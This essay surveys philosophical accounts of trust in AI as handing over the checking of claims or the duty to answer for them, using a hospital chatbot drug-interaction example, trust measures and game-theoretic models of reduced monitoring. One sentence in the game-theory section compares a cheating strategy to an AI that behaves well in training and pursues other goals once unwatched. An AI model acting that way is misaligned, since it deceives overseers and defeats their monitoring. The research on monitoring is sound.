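# Trust in AI as handing over responsibility for checking what is true

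## Relying on what others have checked

People who use AI systems often accept what the systems tell them without checking whether it is true. Philosophers studied the same habit between people long before AI existed, mainly in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. In one family of views, trusting a source means handing over to it either the job of checking a claim or the responsibility of answering for it. Checking means finding out whether a claim is true by some means other than its source's say-so. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can take over either role when its users cannot check its output, and the answer matters to hospitals, courts and anyone else who uses such systems.

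### What can change hands

Suppose a patient who takes heart tablets has just been prescribed an antibiotic. She asks the chatbot on her hospital's website whether she can take the two together. It replies that she can, and she takes both. She has no training in pharmacology, and asking again would only give her another answer from the same source.

Three things might have passed from her to someone else. The first is the work of checking, which here means looking the pair up in a drug interaction reference, reading the studies, or asking someone who has. The second is answerability, the duty to give reasons for the claim when someone challenges it and to accept blame if it is wrong. The third is the loss if the claim is false, which in this case begins with harm to her heart.

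The work of checking, the duty to answer for an error, and the loss it causes can fall to different parties. Suppose a hospital pharmacist checked the chatbot's answers on common drug pairs last month, including the patient's pair. The pharmacist has done the work, but the hospital, which offers the chatbot under its own name, may well have to answer for an error. The patient still bears the loss, because she is the one with the arrhythmia. Compensation would later move some of that loss to the hospital or its insurer, but only the part that money covers. If no pharmacist had checked the answers, the hospital might still have to answer for the error. If the patient's sister were a pharmacist and looked up the pair for her, the sister would have done the checking, but the hospital's duty to answer for what its chatbot told the patient would be no smaller.

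A patient may stop checking a chatbot's answers even though nobody else is checking them. The company that built the chatbot may assume that the hospital will review the answers, while the hospital assumes that the company has tested them, and a line at the foot of the page advises patients to consult a doctor. To the patient, this feels the same as handing the checking over to someone else.

### Hardwig's formula

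Much of the modern discussion of checking goes back to *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a paper about human experts. Hardwig began with the many things he believed without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. By evidence he meant anything that helps establish that a claim is true, including sound arguments. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and life is too short. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief when only someone else has the evidence for it.

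Hardwig proposed that such a belief can still rest on a good reason. Let p be a claim, A a person who has evidence for it, and B a person who has none. B can have good reason to believe p when the following holds:

*B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.*

A's reasons concern the claim itself. In the drug case, they might be trial results or measurements of how one drug slows the breakdown of the other. B's reasons concern A, chiefly whether A has carried out the inquiry that the claim requires. Hardwig went further and denied that B's reasons are evidence for p at all. He pointed out that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence, because the same studies support it as before. He granted in a footnote that the concept of evidence is delicate enough for someone to resist this, but he maintained that B's reasons depend logically on A's.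 If A turns out to have had no evidence, B may have been perfectly reasonable, but nothing B has can replace the missing studies.

This dependence limits what a chain of authority can do. B may never meet A, but may have good grounds for relying on a third person, C, who in turn has good grounds for thinking that A's evidence supports the claim. Such a chain can be any length, but it is sound only if it ends with a person who holds the evidence. For example, nobody can establish that two drugs are safe together by finding out what people believe about them.

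A layperson, on Hardwig's account, may be unable to check in four ways:

1. The layperson has not carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence.
2. The layperson lacks the competence to carry it out, and may never be able to acquire it. Hardwig, remembering a losing struggle with first-year calculus, doubted that any amount of effort would get him the evidence for relativity physics.
3. The layperson cannot judge the merits of the evidence that the expert has gathered. Hardwig thought he might understand studies of how mass media affect voters, but he did not know enough about research methods to say whether they were good studies.
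4. The layperson may not even understand the evidence or see how it supports the claim.

The patient is in all four positions at once. Links from the chatbot to the studies behind each reply would help a user who merely has not looked at the evidence, but they would do much less for a user who could read the studies and still have no idea whether to believe them.

Hardwig nonetheless held that belief on these terms is rational. If it were irrational to believe things without holding the evidence, he argued, a very large share of what people believe in any complex culture would be unavoidably irrational. People would also become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller fraction of the evidence. He thought this paradoxical. A patient who insisted on working out drug interactions for herself would only replace a tested opinion with a crude one. This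 was the core of Hardwig's reply to Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself.

The argument persuasively establishes that deference, adopting a source's judgement in place of one's own, must sometimes be rational, but it leaves open when. Hardwig acknowledged that a layperson can do little to pick the right source. A patient might catch the more obvious quacks by asking good questions, but to confirm a suspicion that his doctor was incompetent, he would generally have to know what doctors know. He could ask other physicians about the local cardiologists, but then he would have to trust those physicians too. Hardwig conceded that rational deference becomes impossible where people cannot find out who the experts are.

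His fallback was that even a badly chosen expert will have a better opinion than the layperson. This depends on his definition of an expert as someone whose inquiry into the subject has been sustained and systematic, which makes error less likely but still possible. A patient using a chatbot needs a different reason to trust its answers. That reason might be the chatbot's reliability, meaning the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated range of cases, or the knowledge that someone at the hospital has reviewed the answers. In the example, she hasn't been told how reliable the chatbot is or whether anyone has reviewed its answers.

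### Opacity and the broken trail

The patient's chain ends, with luck, with pharmacologists who measured what happens when people take both drugs. They published their findings, editors copied the findings into prescribing references, and the chatbot's developers trained it on text that may have included both the published findings and the references. The chatbot's reply may still not be based on that evidence, and the patient can't tell from its tone, because a chatbot can produce correct and baseless sentences with the same assurance.

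Opacity makes the question hard to settle. A system is opaque when people cannot follow, in the detail that matters, how it reaches its outputs. This is different from the patient's ignorance of medicine. She cannot follow her cardiologist's reasoning either, but another cardiologist could go through it and tell her whether it is sound. If the chatbot is opaque, neither the other cardiologist nor the engineers who built the system can retrace the steps that led to its reply.

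Philosophers of science apply a similar word to relations between people. Rolin, in *Trust in Science* (2020), draws on Susann Wagenknecht's work on research groups, in which a scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if the scientist lacks the expertise to gather and analyse the colleague's evidence. It is translucent if the scientist has the expertise but took no part in that work because the group divided the labour. In Wagenknecht's sense, a patient's dependence on a pharmacist is opaque, while a fellow pharmacist's is translucent. The pharmacist is no better able than the patient to retrace how an opaque machine produced its reply, but can still look up the two drugs. Opacity prevents people from inspecting how an answer was produced, but those who know where to find independent evidence and how to read it can still check the answer against it.

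### Experts who do not check each other

Hardwig argued that his formula applies to experts as well as laypeople, because experts also rely on evidence they do not have themselves. His main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. The team measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles, and many of its members would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. The experimentalists could not have made the revisions to theory that their results might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig left readers to choose between two descriptions of such a case. Either individuals can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community of researchers knows the result and no single member does.

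In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig asked what gives one scientist good reason to believe that another has good reasons. His answer was the other scientist's character. As Rolin sets it out, the colleague must be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Even competence depends on character, since keeping up with a field takes discipline and persistence. Hardwig decided that fear of exposure could not replace good character, because "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Much scientific knowledge therefore rests on trust in colleagues' character. Karen Frost-Arnold, whose work Rolin also discusses, adds in support that peer review was never a means of auditing every stage of a project, and that universities and journals often have no effective way to punish a cheat.

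Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, noticed that the two papers fit together oddly, because trust does not appear in the formula. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, justified belief already connects them and trust is not needed. The version of the formula for knowledge is close to trivial. If B knows that A knows p, then p must be true, since nobody can know a falsehood, and B can infer p and so know it too. On Kappel's reading, trust becomes necessary when researchers go ahead without sufficient evidence that their colleagues have done their part, and without any sign that they have not. That seems right, and it describes the patient better than the formula does, because she has the hospital's name at the top of the page and no particular reason for suspicion.

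Other philosophers think Hardwig overstated how little people have to go on. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* (2020), report the objection from Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman that hearers usually have plenty of indirect evidence, such as agreement among several sources, signs of sincerity and competence, and an expert's record of successful predictions. Miller replies by comparing two scientists who each rely on a different colleague and have exactly the same evidence that the colleague is trustworthy. One colleague has solid data and the other has defective data, and only the scientist who relies on the first gains knowledge. Since the two scientists are otherwise in the same position, the difference must lie in the data their colleagues have.

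The same comparison applies to two patients at different hospitals who read the same reassuring reply on equally reassuring pages. A pharmacist has checked the interaction at one hospital and nobody has at the other, but neither patient can tell from the screen whether anyone checked.

Even before chatbots gave medical advice, the people answerable for scientific claims were also becoming less likely to have checked them. The lead author of a scientific paper has traditionally been responsible for it. Miller and Freiman describe how this arrangement weakens as more coauthors contribute work outside the lead author's expertise. In commercial drug research, it has become increasingly difficult to identify anyone who can take responsibility for a trial's outcomes, and some lead authors merely put their names to ghostwritten papers. The studies that a patient's medical advice ultimately relies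 on may be of this kind.

### Trust and reliance

So far, "trust" has meant little more than going ahead without evidence of one's own. Most philosophers use the word more narrowly. They distinguish it from reliance, which is acting or believing on the assumption that someone or something will perform as expected. People rely on chairs, on the weather and on each other. Philosophers usually define trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires.

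The standard form of the distinction between trust and reliance comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which proposed that to trust people is to depend on their good will towards one, rather than on their habits, fears or self-interest. Customers whose local shop has sold poisoned food may have to go on buying there. They rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, or on the security guard, but they no longer trust. A person who merely relies on others can be disappointed by them, but only a person who trusts them can be betrayed. Kant, for example, kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but they would have had no grounds to feel that he had let them down.

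Baier also described trust in a way that fits the idea of handing something over. A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B gets some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has taken on more than the parents entrusted, even with kind intentions.

Betrayal is a useful but fallible test of trust. The main exception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* is "therapeutic" trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car while half expecting the worst, hoping the gesture will make the teenager more responsible. If the car comes back dented, they can hardly claim betrayal. The role of good will is also contested. Katherine Hawley, whose account appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, replaced it with commitment. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's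 surplus lunch relies on the colleague's poor judgement of quantities. It makes sense to feel betrayed when there is none left over only if the colleague has in some way undertaken to bring the food.

Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, an overview of the field, distinguishes expecting *that* someone will wash the dishes, which is a prediction, from expecting it *of* them, which holds them to a norm. Either expectation can exist without the other. The patient may expect that the chatbot will be right, as she expects that her alarm clock will ring. She may also expect of the hospital that somebody has checked. If the reply is wrong, she will be disappointed in the chatbot and may feel betrayed by the hospital.

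"Reliance" has more than one meaning in this literature. In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues against Hardwig that scientists do not need to trust one another, because they can rely on one another instead. For Machery, trusting a colleague means assuming that the colleague succeeds in having good reasons for a report, while relying on a colleague means assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters in this sense, although even the best miss more often than they hit. Likewise, a lost hiker may follow a hesitant stranger's directions but ask again when they meet someone else.

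This shows that research could continue among people who doubt each other's results, because there is another person to ask. A patient who adopts the hiker's attitude will call a pharmacist before she takes the tablets, so she has arranged her own check rather than leaving it to the chatbot.

Most writers treat the exchange between the stranger and the hiker as testimony, in which a hearer believes a claim because the speaker made it. Dormandy observes that the hearer's evidence in such an exchange is about the speaker and not the subject, which is the same division Hardwig makes. A chatbot's reply is testimony only if a chatbot can be a speaker in the required sense, and writers disagree about whether it can. Karen Jones held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed that an agent might be "natural or artificial".

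### One phrase, two transfers

"Trust as handing over checking" covers several views. Some concern the work of checking. On these views, to trust is to stop finding out for oneself and to stop monitoring, where monitoring means spending time or money to make sure that the party one depends on does as expected. Baier's interest in what people save by not monitoring belongs here. Other views concern who must answer for a claim. On these views, a hearer who believes a speaker gains the right to refer challengers to that speaker, who must then give reasons or take the blame. Neither kind of trust transfers the loss, so a patient who trusts in either sense can still end up in an ambulance.

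The patient needs different facts under the two versions. Suppose she learns that the chatbot answered correctly for 998 of a thousand drug pairs in a test. If trusting the chatbot means handing over the work of checking, she now knows most of what she needs to decide whether to stop checking. If it means handing over answerability, she still needs to know who would have to explain themselves to her if the chatbot is wrong about her pair.

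## Trust as leaving off checking

Some philosophers hold that trust consists wholly or largely in not monitoring. On this view, the patient trusts the chatbot when she takes both tablets without looking up the combination or ringing a pharmacist. She need not think the chatbot wishes her well or has promised her anything, so the view extends easily to machines. It also makes trust measurable, because researchers can measure how often people check and how much they spend on checking.

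### What people save by not checking

In a 2013 commentary on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Baier wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, quote the passage and point out that economising on checks does not mean stopping them. An employer who reads one report in twenty still trusts the person who writes them, though less than an employer who reads none. Baier added that people who step up their audits trust less and rely on supervision, threats and sanctions instead.

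In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Taddeo treats "delegation without supervision" as the mark of trust. Suppose Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop down the road is closed today. Bob believes her and starts thinking about where else to shop. He saves the effort of walking to the shop to look and of asking Alice how she knows. Taddeo concludes that trust is a property of people's dealings with each other, not a separate dealing, much as speed is a property of a journey. Her definition also requires Bob to consider Alice trustworthy, so if he skipped checking only because he was lazy, that would not count as trust.

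Many users of AI may not meet that condition. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) separates two things that Taddeo's definition joins. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something without gathering more information about whether it is up to the task. Reflective trust is the belief that it deserves simple trust. Two colleagues whose countries were once at war may each believe, on good evidence, that the other is trustworthy, and still be unable to stop checking. A tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel may have simple trust and no particular belief about the stranger. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò suggest that some end users of AI resemble the tourist. Learning enough to judge the system would take too much effort, so they use it with no opinion of it, or with a weak one based on the company's reputation. The patient, who has only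 the hospital's name to go on, seems to be one of them.

Arnon Keren's *Trust and Belief* (2014) explains why people who trust someone leave off checking. As Loi and colleagues summarise it, whatever supports trusting someone, such as their competence or conscientiousness, is also a reason not to monitor them. It silences the reasons for taking precautions rather than outweighing them. Suppose a patient decides not to call the pharmacist because she thinks an error is unlikely and the call would take half an hour. She has weighed a precaution against the time it would take. A patient who trusts her cardiologist in Keren's sense does not make this calculation. She does not treat the small chance of error as a reason to ring a second doctor, and she may properly disregard some of the evidence about how trustworthy her cardiologist is. This would explain why the cardiologist might take offence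 if a patient who claimed to trust her asked other doctors for their opinions.

### Ropes, phones and the unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes trust as a state of mind, an attitude of not questioning. To trust something to do a job is to not question that it will do it, and to trust a source on some subject is to not question the information it gives on that subject. Nguyen's examples of such sources include a watch, a phone's calendar, Google Search and a person's own memory.

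People who trust something tend to accept at once that it will work and to dismiss questions about whether they should accept this. To reopen the question, they need stronger evidence than would have decided it while it was still open. Someone who trusts a friend on film trivia can doubt one claim about a cast list and still trust the friend about films. Trust ends when any ordinary doubt is enough to make the person start questioning again.

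Trust in this sense differs from reliance. A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on the rope, and may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but still cannot stop worrying about it. The trainer Arno Ilgner has such climbers jump repeatedly from just above their last anchor until falling bores them. They already had good evidence about the rope, but the practice lets them stop thinking about it. Nguyen describes losing the same ability after a head-on collision. Nguyen had the same opinion of other drivers as before and still needed to rely on them, but could no longer drive without suspicion.

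Nguyen also takes up Baier's test, on which trust is present where betrayal is possible. Earthquake survivors speak of being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen thinks this is because people build some things into their own thinking and movement, and feel alienated when one of them fails. A bookshelf that collapses is only annoying, but a phone that starts scrolling at random feels like a hand one can't control. People can feel this without thinking the phone is morally guilty. Philosophers who work on testimony tend to find this use of "trust" bizarre, but Nguyen cares more about the state than the word for it. That seems the right priority, since people do stop questioning their phones, whatever the state is called.

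Someone who trusts in this way accepts errors as readily as truths. Google Search is built from modules made by thousands of researchers and institutions, and many of those modules keep changing after users stop paying attention. Ferrario and colleagues observe that developers retrain many AI systems, so the same person may get different outputs at different times. A patient who checked a chatbot's first twenty answers in spring and found them all correct may be using a different model under the same name by autumn.

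Taddeo calls this habit "trust and forget". Her example is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended over two years, the program had wrongly rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

### A measure of trust

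If trusting means checking less, trust should come in degrees. Loi and colleagues built a measure of how strongly one party trusts another to achieve a particular goal. All its inputs are the truster's own estimates, made before the work begins. G is what the truster gains if the other party succeeds, and L is what the truster loses if they fail. The planned cost of monitoring is m, and p(m) is the probability of success that the truster expects at that level of monitoring. The stakes, S, are the expected value of relying on the other party:

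*S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L*

"Stakes" here means expected gain minus expected loss, so the stakes fall as L rises. This differs from ordinary speech, where the stakes are what someone could lose.

In the paper's example, Claire is a chief executive whose employees are to carry out an innovation project. Success would bring in $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. She plans to spend $65,000 worth of time on monitoring, which she thinks gives the project an 86 per cent chance of success. Her stakes are 0.86 × $150,000 − 0.14 × $100,000 = $115,000.

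Two axioms connect these quantities to trust:

- With the truster's view of the other party's reliability held fixed, more monitoring means less trust.
- With monitoring held fixed, higher stakes mean more trust.

G and L also stay fixed in these comparisons, so under the second axiom the stakes can rise only if the truster comes to think the other party is more reliable. The axiom therefore does not imply that people trust more when more money is involved.

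To turn the axioms into a number, the authors assume that each small addition to monitoring reduces trust, t, at a rate that depends on how much trust is left and on the stakes at that point:

*dt/dm = −t^q / S(m)*

Trust starts at 1 when there is no monitoring, and the number q controls how quickly it declines. The formula is simple when q is 2:

*t(m) = 1 / (1 + I(m))*

Here I(m) is the area under the curve 1/S between zero monitoring and m. Calculating it requires Claire's confidence at every level of monitoring up to $65,000. She gives the project a 60 per cent chance of success with no monitoring, and says that enough monitoring would make success certain. The paper draws a straight line through these answers, which reaches certainty at $100,000 and passes through 86 per cent at $65,000. Along this line the stakes rise from $50,000 to $115,000, and the area is the natural logarithm of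 115,000/50,000, or about 0.83. Claire's trust is therefore 1/1.83, or 0.55, where 1 is full trust.

The measure usefully separates trust from confidence. Claire is 86 per cent confident of success, but much of that confidence comes from her own supervision. On the straight line, every dollar she spends on monitoring also adds one dollar to the stakes, so after paying for it she expects to be $50,000 ahead whether she monitors or not. Two executives in her position could expect the same profit and differ only in how closely they watched their staff, and the measure would reflect that difference.

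The exact figure deserves less weight, because Claire's trust drops to 0.43 if q is close to 1 instead of 2. To find the right q, the authors propose asking her how much she would trust the team at two very low levels of monitoring, so the calculation still depends on people's own reports of how much they trust.

### Believing an answer

Loi and colleagues limit their model to practical trust, which is trusting someone to achieve a goal, and set aside trust in what a speaker says. Taddeo and Nguyen do not exclude the second kind. One of Taddeo's examples is Bob's belief about the shop, and Nguyen defines trust in sources of information. The next question is whether the formula also covers trust in what a speaker says.

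Suppose, roughly, that taking the antibiotic today is worth $300 to the patient and that a heart problem would be as bad for her as losing $50,000. She has heard that the chatbot got 998 of every 1,000 drug pairs right. If she acts on its answer without checking, her stakes are 0.998 × $300 − 0.002 × $50,000, or about $199. Suppose also that calling a pharmacist would take $10 worth of her time and settle the matter. If she plans to call, and confidence again rises in a straight line, her trust in the chatbot is 0.96 by the formula with q = 2.

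That result cannot be right, because the patient intends to let the pharmacist decide. Claire can spend $65,000 on supervision and still leave the project to her team, but the patient's $10 call repeats the chatbot's whole job. The formula compares the price of a check with the stakes and leaves out how much of the work the check replaces. Many factual claims cost little to verify compared with what is at stake if they are wrong, so the formula would often assign strong trust to people who had verified everything.

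The formula also counts gains and losses, which affect whether the patient should take the tablets but not whether the chatbot's answer is true. A more valuable antibiotic would be no more likely to mix safely with her heart medicine. At best, the formula measures her readiness to act on the answer. The broader view also covers belief, since a person can believe what a chatbot tells them without checking it.

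### Trust as efficient reliance on AI

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) applies the idea directly to AI. Loi and colleagues count something as reliance only if both parties share the goal, which excludes Kant's neighbours and presumably a climber's rope. Ferrario uses a wider notion that includes relying on microwave ovens and the tide, and holds that all reliance involves some trust. On this view, even Baier's customers at the shop that sold poisoned food would have a little trust in the shopkeeper.

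Ferrario thinks people expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is appropriate if people follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. It is efficient if they waste little time and effort, and calibrated if they rely on the system because of what it can actually do. On this account, trust is the efficiency of appropriate reliance.

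The example is a pulmonologist who uses an AI system to decide whether chest X-rays show COVID-19. He follows its correct predictions and rejects its mistakes, but this takes him a long time. He rereads the documentation, interrupts colleagues on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has a data engineer build an interface for inspecting the system. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort, so they trust the system more.

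Suppose the hospital requires every doctor to do a fixed set of checks. The pulmonologist cannot monitor the system less than that, but his trust can still grow if he becomes more confident in the system while doing the same checks. This follows from the second axiom of Loi and colleagues, and it means that a doctor who does the required checks does not necessarily distrust the system.

Ferrario concedes that doctors usually cannot tell, at the moment of decision, whether a prediction is correct. If they could, they would not need the system. So a doctor who checks less cannot know at the time whether this is efficient or careless, and can find out only from a record of later outcomes. Ferrario's answer is to spend time early on learning how the system behaves, which lowers the pulmonologist's trust for now but may justify lighter checking later. This is sensible advice for someone who will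 read thousands of scans, but the patient has one question and no later cases in which to make up the time. Ferrario also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically.

### Checking less as a winning strategy

People often check everything at first, then check less as a good record builds up. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) ask when this habit is beneficial in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy others who are doing better. The same five researchers explain how their model works in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025). An earlier study using evolutionary game theory, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), treated trust as a shortcut people use to simplify their dealings.

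Two players meet for 50 rounds on average, and in each round they either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns nothing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than 1 and the cooperator loses out, so cheating is tempting. In a Stag Hunt, cheating earns less than 1, so each player does best to cooperate as long as the other does. Players do not automatically know what their partner has just done. In most of the runs, finding out costs 0.25. The players choose among five strategies:

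| Strategy | How it plays | When it monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, then simply cooperates; returns to tit-for-tat for good if it catches a defection | Every round at first, then about one round in four |
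| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until it has won the partner's trust, then always defects | Only until it has won that trust |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat becomes less common as the cost of monitoring rises, and trust-based cooperation is the most successful strategy at intermediate costs. At high costs, constant defection becomes the most common strategy, but the population still cooperates more when trust-based strategies are available. In the Stag Hunt, trust-based strategies make little difference unless players sometimes act by mistake, because unconditional cooperators do well there and have no monitoring costs.

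Trust survives the exploiters because occasional checks catch them soon enough. A player who checks one round in four will, on average, suffer about four defections before noticing. Even at the model's highest temptation, a payoff of 2 per round, the exploiter gains about 8, whereas a partner who kept cooperating could have earned nearly 47 over the same rounds. If the player checks only one round in 25, the exploiter gets away with about 21 defections, worth up to 43, and cheating comes much closer to earning as much as cooperating. This fits Perret and colleagues' finding that such light monitoring lowers cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it raises cooperation in games where cheating does less damage.

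In the model, trust also helps when players make mistakes. A tit-for-tat player punishes every slip, and the partner then retaliates. Players who have stopped checking miss most slips, so cooperation continues. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit is greatest when players do the opposite of what they intended in 2 or 3 per cent of rounds. This result does not carry over to checking facts, because the benefit comes from not retaliating. A patient gains nothing by overlooking a wrong answer about her tablets.

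Other assumptions also fit chatbots poorly. In the model, a check always reveals the truth, both players are equally able to check, and they meet many times. The researchers fix the trust threshold and the rate of later checks in advance, and trust never returns once a player has lost it. A patient who asks a chatbot a single question never reaches the threshold, and she cannot verify the answer conclusively on her own. The model fits better when a company repeatedly audits an AI system. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once its developers stop watching closely.

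Their definition of trust requires no knowledge of what goes on inside anyone's head, so experimenters can use it with both people and machines. They propose giving users advice from an AI system, letting them pay to verify it, and recording how often they do. If their model describes people well, users should verify less often as the system's good record grows and when verification costs more.

### Not checking for other reasons

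An experimenter who measures trust by counting checks will mistake some people for trusting when they have stopped checking for other reasons, such as monitoring being useless. Loi and colleagues imagine a helper who misunderstands feedback and forgets corrections. His employer gives him simple tasks and lets him do them badly, because supervision would be wasted on him. If he became more conscientious, the employer would have more reason to supervise him, because he would learn from it. Loi and colleagues conclude that being trustworthy cannot simply mean giving others a reason to monitor less.

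They maintain, however, that strong trust can arise even when the truster does not think highly of the other party, for instance because close monitoring is not feasible. In footnotes they add that the measure will tend to be low in such cases, because the truster's expectations will be low. But the formula sets trust at 1, its value for complete trust, whenever there is no monitoring and the stakes are positive, even if expectations are low. With Claire's gains and losses, the stakes turn positive as soon as her confidence passes 40 per cent. If she could not monitor the team and gave it a 41 per cent chance of success, she would expect it to fail, and the formula would still give a value of 1, though it would be more natural to say that she was gambling.

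Checking can also take too much effort. Taddeo points out that using an algorithm would stop being worthwhile if people had to supervise every run. A patient who feels no need to ring the pharmacist and one who wants to but cannot get through look the same if we only count checks, but Nguyen's account distinguishes them. If the second patient takes the tablets and lies awake listening to her heartbeat, she is relying on the chatbot while still questioning it, so on his account she does not trust it.

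Finally, a person may stop checking because someone forbids it. Loi and colleagues consider a person who stops monitoring under threat, and they rightly say that the threat does not make the other party more trustworthy. But their measure of trust depends on the level of monitoring, not on the reason for it, so it still rises. Conversely, a doctor who trusts a system completely may still go through compulsory checks by rote, and the amount of checking would then understate the doctor's trust.

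These cases suggest that not checking is evidence of trust but not the whole of it. Why the person does not check also matters, and Keren's and Nguyen's accounts capture this better than either measure. Keren requires a reason based on the merits of the trusted party, which rules out threats, helplessness and lack of time. Nguyen requires only a settled habit of not asking, which has the advantage of covering a toddler who eats whatever a parent hands over. Both accounts are less convenient to apply than counting checks. An experimenter could recover some of that convenience by making verification free and effortless for some users. If they still did not verify, neither expense nor effort could be the explanation.

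### No one need take over

None of these accounts requires anyone else to do the checking that the truster stops doing. Nguyen describes believing someone on trust as deferring to deliberation that took place elsewhere. That fits believing a cardiologist who has thought about the case, but the truster's attitude is the same when no one has thought about it.

Trust, on Nguyen's account, also doesn't require anyone to accept a duty to answer for mistakes. Nguyen contrasts this with Benjamin McMyler's view that when others take a speaker's word, the speaker has voluntarily accepted responsibility for it. Nguyen imagines following a stranger across treacherous ground and stepping wherever the stranger steps. The stranger may not know that anyone is behind. The follower still trusts the stranger, but if the follower sinks into a bog, the stranger doesn't have to answer for it.

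The same feature allows people to trust machines, since trust on this view requires neither goodwill nor commitments from the thing trusted. Sanford Goldberg has suggested that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really holding its makers to account. Nguyen replies that the makers of some systems no longer understand them, and that a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know its condition, not the factory's intentions. This is a good argument that people can trust objects themselves, but it leaves open who should be held accountable if the rope breaks.

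Those who apply this view to AI address responsibility separately from their definitions of trust. Taddeo calls for policies that assign liability among the designers, providers and users of digital technologies. Ferrario and colleagues hold that current AI systems cannot have moral obligations, but that their developers may have obligations to the people who trust them. Suppose two hospitals offer the same chatbot, and one accepts responsibility for its answers while the other disclaims it in small print. A patient who reads neither notice and checks nothing trusts the chatbot equally at both hospitals, although only the first has agreed to be accountable to her if it is wrong.

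## Trust as passing the duty to justify a claim

Another group of philosophers considers whether anyone has agreed to answer for a claim central to trusting it. They hold that a speaker who tells someone something takes on a duty to justify it, and that a hearer who believes the speaker gains a right to refer anyone who challenges the claim back to the speaker. Philosophers call this epistemic buck-passing, though the hearer isn't shirking, because the speaker has already accepted the duty. Trust in this sense means believing the speaker, which doesn't require the hearer to stop checking. A hearer who also looks the claim up can still complain to the speaker if it turns out to be false.

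### A claim told, repeated and challenged

Suppose the patient ignores the chatbot and asks a pharmacist whether she can take the two medicines together. The pharmacist looks at her record and says that she can. That evening, the patient tells her brother that the tablets are safe together. He says that some antibiotics upset the heart's rhythm and asks how she knows this one doesn't. She answers that the pharmacist told her, and that he should ask the pharmacist, so he rings the pharmacy in the morning.

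The pharmacist took on a duty to justify her answer when she gave it, though she owes nobody any reasons until someone asks for them. When the patient told her brother, she became a speaker too and now owes him a justification. She can provide it by naming the person who told her, without learning any pharmacology. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* gives the example of someone whose friend Frost has said that a library does not have Shakespeare's diaries. If a third person doubts this, the hearer can reply that Frost said so and need not search the catalogue or the shelves.

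The patient does owe her brother an accurate report. If the pharmacist cleared one antibiotic and the patient told her brother that antibiotics in general were fine, he can ask the pharmacist to justify only the claim about that one antibiotic, and the patient has to justify the broader claim herself.

When the brother rings, the pharmacist has to give her reasons. She might describe the studies, or say she relied on a prescribing reference, in which case its editors have to answer the challenge. The challenge passes back along Hardwig's chain until it reaches someone who has the evidence, if anyone does. If the pharmacist can neither give reasons nor name a source, the brother can fairly criticise her for speaking without enough evidence. She should then withdraw the claim, and the patient will have nobody to refer him to.

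The patient has gained two rights, which Boyd (2022) separates in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*. The first is the right to pass challenges to the speaker, and the second is the right to blame the speaker if the claim is false. Boyd explains this kind of blame using the example of an artist who fills a park with convincing holograms of cherry blossom. A visitor who believes that the trees are in bloom can blame the artist for setting up the conditions for a mistake. But the artist never told the visitor anything, and so has not done "shoddy epistemic work" on the visitor's behalf, as a pharmacist who guesses has done for the patient.

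### What the speaker takes on

Brandom's *Asserting* (2019), a reprint of an essay from 1983, contains the most general version of the idea. For Brandom, a speaker who asserts something both licenses others to use the claim, by repeating it or drawing conclusions from it, and undertakes to justify it if someone challenges it. The patient uses her licence when she concludes that she need not put off the antibiotic until she has finished her heart tablets, and the licence is worth having because somebody has undertaken to justify the claim.

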